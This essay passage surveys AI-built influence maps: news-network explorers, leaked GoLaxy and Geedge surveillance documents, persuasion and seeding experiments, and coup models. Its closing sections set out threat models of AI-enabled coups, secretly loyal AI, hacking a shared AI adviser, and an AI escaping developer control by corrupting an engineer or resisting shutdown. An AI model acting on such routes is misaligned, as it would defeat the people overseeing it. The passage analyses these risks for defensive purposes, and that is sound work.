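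Being on such a list can cost a company money. In the first three trading days after the January release, companies that news reports linked to Epstein lost about 3.7% of their value after adjusting for the movement of the market as a whole, or about $1.4 billion for a typical company in the index. Many of these companies had not been accused of anything. Using their own method, the researchers found more than four times as many connected companies as the news had. They published totals rather than naming the 841 directors, which is the right choice when a list's error rate is unknown.

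### Public explorers and the Panama Papers

Others have put searchable networks of the Epstein documents online, where names can't be hidden. beSpacific's *Epstein Document Network Explorer* describes one that used language models to extract relations from e-mails released by a committee of the House of Representatives. The site carries a warning that there are probably errors and omissions. Readers can click on any relation to see its source document, with the people concerned highlighted, and decide whether the relation is real. This is a weaker safeguard than checking the relations before publication, because few readers will open the source, but it makes false relations possible to correct.

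A second explorer invites readers to correct a document's transcription or suggest a better category for it. One of its pages, *HOUSE OVERSIGHT 020174*, shows how little a name in these files may mean. The page lists people mentioned in the document, a passage about mass surveillance that quotes Edward Snowden, who leaked American intelligence secrets in 2013. A program that linked everyone named in the files to Epstein would include Snowden because of this passage.

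The Economist worked with the makers of Jmail, a site that presents Epstein's e-mails as an inbox, to count the messages exchanged with each contact. According to FlowingData, most of the e-mail was with staff and business partners. Most other exchanges were roughly balanced, but Epstein wrote repeatedly to one prominent contact and got few replies. A map that showed only a link between the two, or even their total number of messages, would hide this imbalance. The project also used a language model to give e-mails an "alarm index". This score can help a journalist choose what to read first, but it is only a model's rating of the text and doesn't establish that anything improper happened.

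Journalists made careful use of such a map in the Panama Papers investigation, before the era of large language models. In 2016 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists and its partners published stories based on 11.5 million files leaked from Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that set up offshore companies. Software turned scanned pages into text and indexed the whole collection, so reporters in dozens of countries could search for people they knew to be important at home. The leak also contained the firm's own records of its clients, which the consortium loaded into a graph database, a program that stores nodes and ties and can follow chains of them. A reporter who found a politician's relative among the shareholders of one company could follow the ties to the agent who had ordered the company and to other companies with the same owner.

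Most of the ties in that graph were legal roles that the law firm had recorded, such as shareholder or director, so no program had to infer them from prose. They could still mislead, because offshore companies often have nominee directors, who lend their names for a fee and control nothing. Some nominees were listed for thousands of companies, so they would rank near the top by degree. The reporters used the graph to find leads, which they then checked against other documents and public registers, and with the people concerned. Iceland's prime minister stepped down within days of a report about an offshore company he had once co-owned. The consortium states in its public database that offshore companies have legitimate uses and that a listing doesn't imply that anyone broke the law.

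Influence maps can also cover people who openly try to shape policy. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026) presents a map of the companies, lobbying firms and others trying to influence American rules on AI.

### What GoLaxy's documents show

A map that helps a journalist find who controls a company can also help a government decide whom to pressure. The best-known evidence of such targeting comes from GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded by a research institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University a link to 399 pages of GoLaxy's internal documents. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, Goldstein pasted passages into a language model to learn what they were about, then asked Brett Benson, a political scientist who speaks Mandarin, to study the documents. Goldstein and Benson have since made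 them public in an online archive, *The GoLaxy Documents*.

The leak probably came from an employee unhappy about pay and working conditions, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). Most of the documents are undated, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023. The leaked documents include internal reports and promotional material, and a company seeking government contracts has reason to exaggerate in both.

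In one document, GoLaxy claims to have profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress. (Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* describes them all as sitting members.) Those listed were all Republicans, though the New York Times thinks the company probably collected information on Democrats too. GoLaxy also claims to track more than 2,000 other American political and public figures and 4,000 right-wing influencers and supporters of Donald Trump. The documents don't show what the company does with these profiles or how detailed they are; a "profile" could be a psychological study or just a folder of public posts.

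The Taiwanese material is much closer to a map of a power structure. Taipei Times (2026) reports on GoLaxy documents that Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei, collected. The documents describe a database with detailed files on the party, career, birthplace, education and religion of 170 Taiwanese politicians. It also covers 75 parties, 1,478 companies, 13,000 religious groups and nearly 24,000 civic organisations. A *knowledge graph*, an extracted map with several kinds of nodes and labelled ties, connects parties to their leaders, offices and locations. A user can look up which politicians organise campaigns against China in a particular place, or which politicians friendlier to China control key political positions.

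The database also holds about 23 million household registration records from non-public sources, roughly one for every person in Taiwan. These records make it possible to distinguish people who share a name, which many programs cannot do from text alone. They also contain personal information that newspapers would not print, so the database is more intrusive than a map of people's public lives.

In another project, GoLaxy was to collect at least 50,000 articles about Taiwan and sort the people in them into hardliners, friends, swing figures and neutrals, with at least 1,000 key people in each group. These categories resemble the signed ties in the Polish news graph. The project's stated purpose was to support divisive campaigns.

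This table separates what GoLaxy seems to have built from what it planned or advertised.

| Item | What the documents support | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles of 117 members of Congress | GoLaxy claims to have them | How detailed they are and what they are for |
| Graph of Taiwanese parties and leaders | GoLaxy built it | How accurate it is and who used it |
| Sorting people from 50,000 articles | A project with numerical targets | Whether GoLaxy completed it |
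| Messages about Hong Kong's security law in 2020 | GoLaxy reported spreading them | Whether they changed anyone's opinion |
| GoPro, an automated propaganda system | GoLaxy advertised it as working | Whether it ever ran a campaign without human operators |

For the Hong Kong campaign, GoLaxy reported that it identified about 180,000 Twitter accounts and then spread messages that played down opposition to the law. Before Taiwan's election in January 2024, it analysed 634,448 posts and replies from one week and recommended messages that could exploit divisions among voters. The New York Times could not establish whether the automated system had produced or distributed any propaganda there.

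GoLaxy denies most of this. It told the New York Times that it had built no bot network or psychological profiling tool and had done no work related to Hong Kong or elections. It said its products relied mainly on open data and that it was independent of the government. But after the newspaper contacted it, the company began removing references to its national security work from its website. Former American officials also said that intelligence agencies had information confirming GoLaxy's work for Chinese intelligence. Its claim to be independent of the government is therefore hard to believe, but the officials' statements don't establish that every product in the documents exists.

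### No measured effect

No published account measures how much GoLaxy's profiles added to a campaign. During the Covid lockdowns, the company used fake Facebook accounts to praise China's pandemic policy. According to the New York Times, this doesn't seem to have made much difference, and public opposition eventually forced China to abandon the policy. In Taiwan, the party that GoLaxy worked against kept the presidency but emerged weaker, and experts disagree about whether the campaign helped weaken it. Former American officials saw no evidence that the company had run operations in the United States.

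In an essay that also ran in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), Goldstein and Benson wrote that GoLaxy was already slipping AI-generated propaganda into everyday online discussion. Ohlberg, a researcher on China, is more cautious, reporting in *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) that the fake accounts in the files were at an early stage of development and that fully autonomous systems seemed to be mostly in testing. GoLaxy had trouble creating fake people on Facebook and was short of money. To avoid detection, it had each fake person post from one device and keep to one time zone, which made the accounts more convincing but harder to multiply.

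Ohlberg's reading is better supported for the period the documents cover, because they contain far more about collecting data than about influencing anyone. But most of the dated files are from before 2024, and language models have improved greatly since then, so GoLaxy may now be able to do much more than the files show. Whether knowing more about people makes them easier to persuade is a separate question, and experiments would be better evidence on it than a company's own reports.

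GoLaxy is also a small part of a large industry. The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) reports that it was valued at $44.2 million in August 2022. Ohlberg traces the market's growth to a 2016 directive that required Chinese government bodies at every level to respond quickly to public criticism. Police departments, universities, hospitals and tax offices now buy software that monitors what people post about them, and many companies compete to sell it. Most of these companies' work is domestic, but even small cities with few foreign contacts increasingly want the software to cover Western platforms.

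### Other databases of people

Taipei Times (2020) reported an earlier leak of a simpler collection, a database of about 2.4 million people around the world, including at least 2,900 political and business leaders in Taiwan. Zhenhua, a Shenzhen company with reported links to the Chinese military and intelligence services, had compiled it mostly from public information such as social media profiles. The report described what the company had collected but not how anyone had used it, and a list of people with their public posts is far from a map of who controls whom.

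The labels a map gives people can be more harmful than the map's size. UpGuard's *Shared Enemy* describes an exposed Chinese monitoring database that listed 319 targets by first name and surname. Most were journalists who covered cybersecurity, and about half worked for the New York Times. The database also tagged contributors to an American conspiracy website with labels such as "counter-revolutionary speech". An official who later searches the database may treat such a label as a fact about the person, when it records the watcher's view of them.

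Published text is only one source for such systems. Geedge Networks sells a commercial version of the software that censors and monitors China's internet. In documents leaked from the company in 2025, Benson and Goldstein (*China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, 2026) found plans to combine each citizen's internet traffic, location and social connections in a single profile. Geedge's research teams were exploring how language models could use such data to predict what people they considered "harmful" would do next, and with whom. Traffic records include people who have never been in the news, so maps built from them would largely avoid the bias towards famous people in maps built from news. Geedge has exported its systems to countries including Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan, but this doesn't show that the predictive part works or that those governments have it.

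The documents from 2024 mention a shortage of advanced chips, after which the researchers turned to knowledge graphs, an older technique. Benson and Goldstein attribute the change to American export controls and argue for keeping them strict. The timing fits their explanation, but they also describe a surge in Chinese demand that would have made chips scarcer anyway. Limits on computing power may therefore slow predictive systems without preventing a government from mapping who knows whom.

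The accuracy of Geedge's predictions is unknown. Benson and Goldstein point out that even a poor system can increase repression, because officials may act against harmless people and everyone else has reason to be afraid. As with hidden controllers, if few people are planning serious opposition, most of the people a test flags will be innocent.

AI companies sometimes learn about this work when its operators use their services. OpenAI has described a user, apparently connected with Chinese law enforcement, who tried to use ChatGPT to draft a status report on covert operations against critics at home and abroad. One report mentioned 300 operators in a single province, so the work still needed many people. The operations also ran models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on local computers for tasks that included profiling targets. OpenAI can close a user's account, but that doesn't stop them from running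 other models on their own computers.

Governments mapped political movements long before they had such tools, and not only in China. Hamadanchy (2026), in written testimony to the House of Representatives, describes COINTELPRO, the FBI programme that infiltrated and disrupted American civil rights and antiwar groups. In 1986 a federal court held it responsible for at least 204 burglaries, the theft of 12,600 documents and the use of 1,300 informants. Prosecutors charged few members of the targeted groups with any crime. A search found no comparable documents showing whether American agencies used AI to map activists in 2025 or 2026, but such use could have remained secret, as COINTELPRO did for years.

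## Experiments on whether knowing people and their ties helps to influence them

A client who pays a company like GoLaxy for profiles of politicians presumably expects the profiles to make those politicians easier to influence. For this to work, a program must extract accurate information about a person from text, and that information must help someone persuade the person or decide whom to approach. Researchers have tested each step separately.

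### Guessing a person's party from what they write

In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked two language models to guess whether the writers of online posts were Republicans or Democrats. Some posts came from 3,511 members of the debating website Debate.org who had stated their party there. Others came from Reddit, where users don't state a party, so the researchers picked 1,000 users from a conservative forum and 1,000 from a Democratic one, all of whom had received approval from other members. They used only the comments these users had written elsewhere on Reddit.

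The models could infer little from a single text. Random guessing would give an F1 of 0.5. GPT-4o, the better of the two models, scored 0.647 on single arguments from Debate.org and 0.624 on a user's comments in a single Reddit forum. The models rated their own confidence from 1 to 5. GPT-4o did no better than chance on the texts it was least confident about, but scored above 0.8 on those where it was most confident.

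Combining texts helped a lot. If a model is right about 60% of texts and its errors are independent, a majority vote over three texts will be right 65% of the time, and one over 25 texts will be right 85% of the time. Real errors are not independent, because a Democrat who writes like a Republican will mislead the model repeatedly. The method that usually worked best was a majority vote among only the texts the model was most confident about. Even without any texts about politics, this raised GPT-4o's score from 0.606 to 0.799 on Reddit and from 0.619 to 0.685 on Debate.org.

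Arguments about religion revealed a Debate.org member's party almost as well as arguments about politics (0.742 versus 0.750). Arguments about sport, music and fashion revealed less. Some of the words that made GPT-4o confident, such as "Tesla" in discussions of cars, had no obvious link to politics.

The party of the people in this study was probably easier to infer than most people's, since they had either announced it or been active in a partisan forum. Inferring which of two parties someone supports is also much easier than working out their place in a power structure. An official's party is usually public, and someone who wanted to influence the official would be more interested in whom the official trusts and what the official is afraid of losing. The study did not test whether a model can infer those things.

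### Whether a profile makes an argument more persuasive

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that personal details help to persuade people. In 600 short online debates, 900 people debated either another participant or GPT-4 on propositions such as requiring school uniforms. Half of the opponents received a profile of the person they were debating, which gave their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

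The table shows the change in the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent's side, for each kind of opponent compared with a human opponent who had no profile.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with a profile | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without a profile | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with a profile | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

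The 81.2% includes both the effect of the profile and any advantage GPT-4 has over humans without one. Comparing GPT-4 with and without a profile isolates the profile's effect, giving 1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49, or odds about 49% higher with the profile. The original paper reported that this difference was statistically significant (P = 0.04). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (September 2026) because of a calculation error. The corrected P value is 0.07, and the confidence interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 with a profile was more persuasive than a human without one, but it doesn't establish that the profile made GPT-4 more persuasive.

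*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured the benefit of personalisation more precisely, in a much larger study. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about political issues, for nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. The researchers tried three kinds of personalisation. The simplest gave the model the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it. The second also used details such as age, gender and party to train the model, and the third used them to train another model that chose the most promising reply.

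Without personalisation, a conversation moved people by 8.5 points on average. Personalisation added 0.43 points (with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64), which is about 5% more, and none of the three methods added more than one point. Hackenburg and colleagues found that several other changes had much larger effects:

| Change | Points gained |
|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.43 |
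| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model (estimate) | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.50 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 3.60 |

The gains are measured from different starting points, so they are only roughly comparable, but the gain from personalisation is clearly the smallest. The most persuasive conversations contained many factual claims and were also less accurate. The researchers estimated that a model set up to be as persuasive as possible would move people by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

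The correction removes much of the apparent conflict between the two studies, because the interval in the smaller study is wide enough to include a small benefit. The format of the debates may explain some of the remaining difference. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage, so it could not present many facts, and choosing the right argument for the person may have mattered more. In the British study, even a model with no profile could learn about people from what they wrote during the conversation, so a profile would add less.

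Personalisation can work only if people respond differently to the same message. If the same argument for a policy is the best one for nearly everybody, a profile adds little. Hackenburg and colleagues think their result is consistent with such differences being small, though they point out that even half a point can matter across a large population.

Other experiments had broadly similar results. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared generic and tailored messages written by GPT-4 in two studies with about 1,800 Americans each. All the approaches moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points, and tailoring gave no clear advantage. But the studies could reliably detect only differences of two points or more, so they would probably have missed a benefit of 0.43 points. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, warned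 against reading their own earlier null result as proof that tailoring doesn't work, since more powerful models might do it better.

The models in all these studies are now old. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), seven newer models shifted political attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did. But the study measured how persuasive the models are in general, not how much a profile would add.

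### The cost of a wrong profile

Errors in a map of people and their ties will sometimes lead to messages tailored to the wrong person. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested the effect of such messages in two experiments with about 650 Americans each. Participants read six appeals from cancer charities, some written by people and some by GPT-4.5, and divided a bonus of ten cents between the charities and themselves. Some appeals were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and the rest were tailored to someone unlike the reader. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see an appeal written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

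In the first experiment, correct tailoring raised no more money than a generic appeal, and false tailoring reduced donations. In the second, readers gave 13.7% of their bonus to a correctly tailored appeal, 11.1% to a generic one and 11.0% to a falsely tailored one. Readers also rated each appeal's persuasiveness from 1 to 7. GPT-4.5's appeals in the second experiment scored 4.93 with correct tailoring, 4.94 with none and 4.55 with false tailoring. The false profiles were deliberately far off, so a profile with one mistaken detail would probably do less harm.

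This also affects how to read studies that favour tailoring. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people rated messages that matched their ideology as more persuasive. More liberal participants were also willing to give more to a politician whose message was liberal instead of conservative, by about $2 out of $100 for each standard deviation in ideology. But the study compared matching messages with mismatched ones, so the difference may come partly from mismatched messages putting people off.

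All of these profiles give demographic details, opinions or values, but not who appointed the person, who funds them or whose advice they follow. The experiments therefore test only part of what a map of power would provide.

### Choosing whom to tell first

A map could also help its holder choose the people who will spread a message furthest. Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2014), in *Using Gossips to Spread Information*, tested this in 213 Indian villages. In each village, they told three to five households about a free phone call that would win every caller either a mobile phone or a cash prize, then counted the calls.

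| How the researchers chose the first households (71 villages each) | Average number of calls |
|---|---|
| At random | 8.1 |
| Village elders, who have some authority | 6.9 |
| People whom other villagers named as good at spreading news ("gossips") | 11.7 |

Choosing gossips brought in nearly 50% more calls than choosing at random. The elders did no better than random households, so authority was a poor guide to who would spread the news. The villagers answered their question well, and it was much more specific than the one Floyd Hunter's informants in Atlanta had to answer.

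In 33 other villages, where the researchers had already mapped the network, the people whom villagers nominated ranked highly on a measure called *diffusion centrality*. Suppose everyone who hears some news passes it on to each contact with probability q. A person's diffusion centrality is the expected number of times people hear the news, counting repeats, within T rounds if it starts with that person.

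In the earlier network of a party, a lawyer and a bank, Anna has four contacts, and those four people have 11 contacts between them, counting Anna each time. If q is 0.5 and the news travels for two rounds, her score is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5² × 11 = 4.75. Eva, the broker with the highest betweenness, scores 3.5, less than Anna, Ben and Clara. The best person to start a rumour may not be the best person to carry a message between two groups, so someone using a map would need to know which kind of centrality suits their purpose.

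The villagers nominated gossips without a map of their network. Banerjee and colleagues show mathematically that people could learn who is central just by counting how often they hear news that started with each person. When the researchers later mapped many of the villages with randomly chosen households, being a nominated gossip still seemed to predict more calls after they accounted for diffusion centrality, though the estimate was less precise. The villagers may have known who was talkative or who got listened to, which a list of ties would not show. Someone who wants to know how news travels in an organisation might learn more by asking a few employees than by reading its published records.

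The experiment was limited to villages of about a thousand people each and to simple news that required little trust. Changing what people do is harder than spreading such news. Elizabeth Paluck, Hana Shepherd and Peter Aronow tried to do this in American schools with a programme in which small groups of pupils took a public stand against conflicts such as bullying. As *The development and pilot testing of an adolescent bullying intervention in Indonesia* explains, the pupils chose which kinds of behaviour to oppose and turned slogans about them into posters. The programme finds well-connected pupils by having everyone name up to ten others they have recently spent the most time with.

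Chierchia, Piera Pi-Sunyer and Blakemore report in *Prosocial Influence and Opportunistic Conformity in Adolescents and Young Adults* that reports of conflict fell by around 25% in a year compared with schools without the programme. This figure alone doesn't show that well-connected pupils mattered, because the programme might have worked with any pupils. But Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow chose the groups at random, and the effect was stronger where a group happened to include more well-connected pupils. This is good evidence that knowing the network can help to change behaviour, at least among children who see one another every day.

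### A few more people chosen at random

Even where a network map helps, telling a few more people at the start may get the same result for less money. Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2025), in *Just a Few Seeds More*, studied the independent cascade model, in which each person who hears some news has one chance to pass it on to each contact. They proved that, in a broad range of random networks, either starting with a few more people (*seeds*) chosen at random spreads the news further than the best possible choice of a slightly smaller number, or even the best choice doesn't spread it far.

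A simplified example shows why. Suppose a town has 10,000 people, and the ties that will actually carry the news join 6,000 of them into one large cluster. Everyone else belongs to a tiny group. Someone with a perfect map can start with one person in the cluster and reach all 6,000. Someone without a map has a 60% chance of hitting the cluster with each random seed, and one hit is enough. With k seeds, the chance that at least one hits is 1 − 0.4ᵏ. Ignoring the tiny groups, the results are:

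| Random seeds | Chance of reaching the cluster | Expected number of people reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 3,600 |
| 2 | 84% | 5,040 |
| 3 | 93.6% | 5,616 |
| 5 | 99.0% | 5,939 |

Five random seeds do almost as well as the perfect choice, without any data on the network. The example overstates the advantage of having a map of the network, because a real map doesn't show which ties will carry a particular piece of news. If those ties connect the town's people only in small groups, a map can identify the largest group, but the news still won't spread far. Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2018) gives an example from an earlier draft in which seven random seeds reached about as many people as five optimal ones.

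The village results are consistent with this. Choosing a few more households at random would have raised the researchers' chance of reaching a gossip, but they did not test how many more they would have needed to match the nominated gossips.

The result depends on one contact being enough to pass something on. People may join a risky protest only when several of their friends have joined, and seeds chosen at random across a city will seldom share any friends. Choosing popular people helps more if the news goes stale after one round, because then only the seeds' own contacts hear it. Extra seeds must also be easy to add. Telling two more households about a prize takes very little effort or money, whereas a conspirator who approaches two more officers doubles or triples the chance that somebody reports the plot.

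### When one person's decision is enough

The researchers in these experiments studied ordinary citizens, villagers and pupils, and measured averages or the number of people reached. Fears about maps of power, however, mostly concern officials, officers and board members, where a single decision can determine the outcome.

Suppose a board of nine is split four against four, with the ninth member undecided. Someone who knows who is undecided needs only one conversation, while someone who approaches two members at random has a 22% chance of reaching the undecided one and would have to approach all nine to be certain. Random seeding can't replace that knowledge, because talking to the other eight helps only if one of them can sway the ninth. A map of the board could therefore be very useful even if tailoring the message added almost nothing, but it would have to show who was undecided, which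 people seldom write down before a vote.

Officials may also be harder to persuade than survey participants. Many deal with lobbyists every week, have advisers who check claims, and hold firm views on their own subjects. In the debate experiment, GPT-4 with a profile no longer had a statistically significant advantage over humans on the topics where people held the strongest opinions, although the estimate was still positive (+64.2%) and the groups were small.

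Someone with power over an official may not need to persuade them. In Dahl's example, the professor's threat to fail the student worked where a polite request had not. The persuasion experiments tested arguments, which are closer to the polite request. A map of who can dismiss, pay or expose whom would show who could make such a threat. No ethics committee would let researchers threaten officials to test how much the map helps, so the evidence will have to come mainly from court trials, leaks and testimony from people who were threatened.

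## Whether such maps could help a few people to concentrate power

No known seizure of power has depended on a map that a program built from text, so the fear that one could rests on reasoning, not past cases. That reasoning holds only if four things are true. First, people who want to take or keep power lack information about who is loyal and who would follow whom. Second, a program can supply that information. Third, having it lets them do something they could not do before. Fourth, their opponents cannot use the same information to stop them.

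### What a ruler cannot find out

Rulers have long had trouble finding out who supports them. Ronald Wintrobe, in *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998), points out that a dictator can use force and money to get praise but can't use them to tell whether it is sincere. When Greek cities sent the Roman emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing, every prize they had for it, he took the praise as sincere and decided that only the Greeks really listened to music. People who fear a dictator hide what they think, so a more powerful dictator may have more reason to worry.

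Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?*, turned this idea into a model. A popular ruler always receives public support. An unpopular one receives it with probability q, which rises with repression because people fear to stay silent. If p is the chance that the ruler is popular before anyone has cheered, the chance that a ruler who gets cheers really is popular is

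p / (p + (1 − p) × q).

The ruler then decides whether to call out the security forces, which is expensive but always saves him. If he doesn't, the opposition decides whether to rebel, and it wins only if he is unpopular. Suppose p is 0.4 and rebelling costs the opposition 30% of what power is worth. Suppose also that calling out the forces costs the ruler 90%, 60% or 10% of what power is worth under light, moderate or heavy repression, since a repressive state already has its forces in place. The model then gives these results for a ruler whom the crowd has cheered:

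| Repression | q | Chance that he is popular | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.1 | 87% | The opposition believes the cheers and stays at home |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 57% | The ruler trusts the cheers, the opposition rebels, and he falls 43% of the time |
| Heavy | 0.9 | 43% | The ruler calls out the forces every time, even when he is popular |

In the model, the ruler and the opposition know the same things. If the ruler under moderate repression could secretly learn whether he was popular, he would call out the forces only when he was unpopular, and he would never fall. Private knowledge could therefore be very valuable to him.

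A map made from published text probably would not give him this knowledge. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu addressed a crowd that party officials had assembled in Bucharest. He was visibly shocked when it jeered, and he was dead within four days. A program that analysed Romania's state-controlled newspapers from that autumn would also have predicted a friendly crowd.

The model deals with a ruler's popularity among the public, but he also has to worry about his ministers and generals. Egorov and Sonin, in *Dictators and Their Viziers*, argue that a capable adviser is dangerous because he can better judge which plotters to take seriously, and so when to betray the ruler. Weak rulers therefore often hire loyal but mediocre advisers. A program that analysed the elite could give a ruler good judgement without a clever adviser, but whoever ran it for him would have the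 same advantage as that adviser.

With a better map, such a ruler might see from career records which candidates for a post owe their careers to him and would lose them if he fell. If he knew who connects two groups of critics, he could separate the groups by moving that person to a distant job. New ties between people who had kept apart might be an early sign of a rival coalition. But all of these are guesses about loyalty based on ties. Two generals who have started to meet may be doing so for family reasons rather than to plan a coup, and a man who owes his career to the ruler may resent that dependence.

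### Whom the officers will follow

People who want to overthrow a government also have an information problem. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) describes Naunihal Singh's theory, which is based on coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and interviews with officers in Ghana. According to the theory, most officers in a coup want to end up on the winning side and avoid a civil war, so they join whichever side they expect the others to join. In the Soviet coup of 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, but Yeltsin's side convinced everyone that the army was deserting the plotters, who then called off their attack on the parliament.

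A ruler who knew how many others each officer was waiting for before rebelling could stop some revolts with a single transfer. Suppose ten officers dislike the government. The first will rebel alone, the second once one other officer has rebelled, the third once two have, and so on, so all ten rebel. If the ruler posts the second officer abroad beforehand, the third sees only one rebel and does not join, and neither do the rest. Posting the tenth officer abroad instead would leave nine rebels.

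No archive records those numbers, and the officers may not know their own. A map can show only substitutes, such as who served under whom and whose opinion the others respect. It also can't create the shared belief that, according to Singh, decides a coup. Plotters have traditionally created that belief by seizing a radio station and announcing that they have already won.

Orbach accepts much of the theory but thinks Singh underrates ideology and civilians. In February 1936, junior officers occupied central Tokyo, and for some hours it looked as if senior generals might join them. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down, and nobody with influence could support it any longer. He normally stayed out of daily government, so a program that ranked people by their part in recorded decisions would probably have placed him well below his ministers.

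Haiti provides a rare test of whether ties reveal plotters. In September 1991 the army overthrew Jean-Bertrand Aristide, an elected president whose policies threatened the profits of rich importers. The American government later imposed sanctions on named people whom it accused of backing the coup. Naidu, Robinson and Young (2021), in *Social Origins of Dictatorships*, compared that list with a network of marriages between elite families. Their theory is that a family works harder for a coup when the families it is tied to are also working for it:

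aᵢ = sᵢ + 0.1 × Σ wᵢⱼaⱼ

Here aᵢ is the effort of family i, sᵢ is what it stands to gain from a dictatorship after costs, and wᵢⱼ is the strength of its marriage ties to family j. Solving these equations for all the families together gives each a centrality score. The researchers mainly used 0.1 for the figure that sets how much the other families' efforts matter, and the results held for a range of other values.

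Among importing families, 55% of the most central tenth were on the sanctions list, compared with 29% of the least central tenth. Among all elite families the figures were 43% and 18%. Old marriage records could therefore help predict who would back a coup. But a president who had used them to pick suspects would have been wrong about 45% of the most central importers and would have missed 29% of the least central ones. The comparison may also overstate how well the records predicted support, since American officials were probably more likely to notice prominent families. Naidu and colleagues warn that the comparison does not prove that centrality caused families to take part.

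### When AI replaces the supporters

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers a much larger change than better maps, namely AI systems that surpass the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design. Governments might replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey a single leader. Someone might train systems to be secretly loyal to them. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves. A head of state could demand exclusive access citing national security, and a chief executive could demand it to save time, while everyone else waited months for a weaker version.

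Mapping is a small part of this argument. The report lists ways a leader with exclusive access could use AI for political strategy, including winning elections, forming alliances, exploiting legal loopholes and removing checks on power. It also mentions surveillance and the selective use of the law against opponents. A good map would help the leader choose allies and targets, but the reasons to worry about AI-enabled coups don't depend on it.

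The main claim implies that maps will matter less in the long run. Dictators have always needed other people to fight, govern and collect taxes for them, and those people could refuse. A leader with an army of obedient machines would no longer need to know which generals were loyal. Maps would therefore be most valuable while rulers still depend on an elite and AI can analyse that elite well. That period may already have begun, though nobody knows how long it will last.

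One of Forethought's scenarios comes close to Singh's theory. Most of a country's military relies on the same AI adviser, and a group of officers hacks it to tell everyone at once that their coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The message would serve the same purpose as the radio broadcast, and each officer would receive it from a source they trusted. The plotters would need control of a system that everyone consulted, but they would not need a map.

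In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), Stead and Hobbs say that unequal access to analysis could tilt "the balance of knowledge power". Their definition of an extreme case requires a small group to gain power through AI, use it to disempower most people, and entrench the result so that nobody can reverse it. A map could help a group gain power and help a government target its critics. It would do little to make the result permanent, because a ruler who depends on people remains vulnerable to them however well he has mapped them.

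*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists a related skill, political strategy, among nine dangerous capabilities that AI developers should test for. It defines political strategy as the social modelling and planning needed to gain and use political influence where many actors are involved, and suggests performance in forecasting competitions about world affairs or political negotiations as one sign of it. Such competitions would miss much of this skill, because forecasters predict what people will do if left alone. A strategist has to predict what they will do after someone has threatened, promoted or bribed one of them, since power, in Dahl's terms, is the difference that an action makes to what is likely to happen.

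Shevlane and colleagues think the most dangerous cases will combine several capabilities. A system that could only map an elite would be useful for looking up information, but one that could also plan over months, write convincing messages and read private files would be much closer to a political operative.

### An AI system with aims of its own

An AI system, and not only a person, might use such a map to pursue goals that neither its developer nor its user gave it. It would need to have such goals as well as the knowledge in the map. Knowing who holds power is not evidence that a system wants to take it.

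The power structure that matters most to an AI system is the small group of people who can retrain it, restrict it or switch it off. Shevlane and colleagues include some knowledge of this group under *situational awareness*, another of the dangerous capabilities they list. A system might know, for example, which company trained it, what kind of people give it feedback and who has administrative access. They also imagine a system escaping its developer's control by corrupting an engineer. To pick the right engineer, it would need to know who has access and who might be open to an approach.

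Restricting who can use mapping software would not help here, because a language model picks up a lot about AI companies and their staff from its training text. It may learn far more at work. A company that gives an AI agent access to its e-mail, calendars and approval system has given it a better map of the company than any outsider could build. The agent needs some of this information to do its job, such as who approves purchases. The practical protection is to limit what the agent can do with what it knows, for instance by requiring several people to approve changes to its permissions. Shevlane and colleagues also recommend testing whether a system seeks power or resists being shut down. These tests address the system's motives, which controlling its knowledge would not reveal.

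### What the sceptics say

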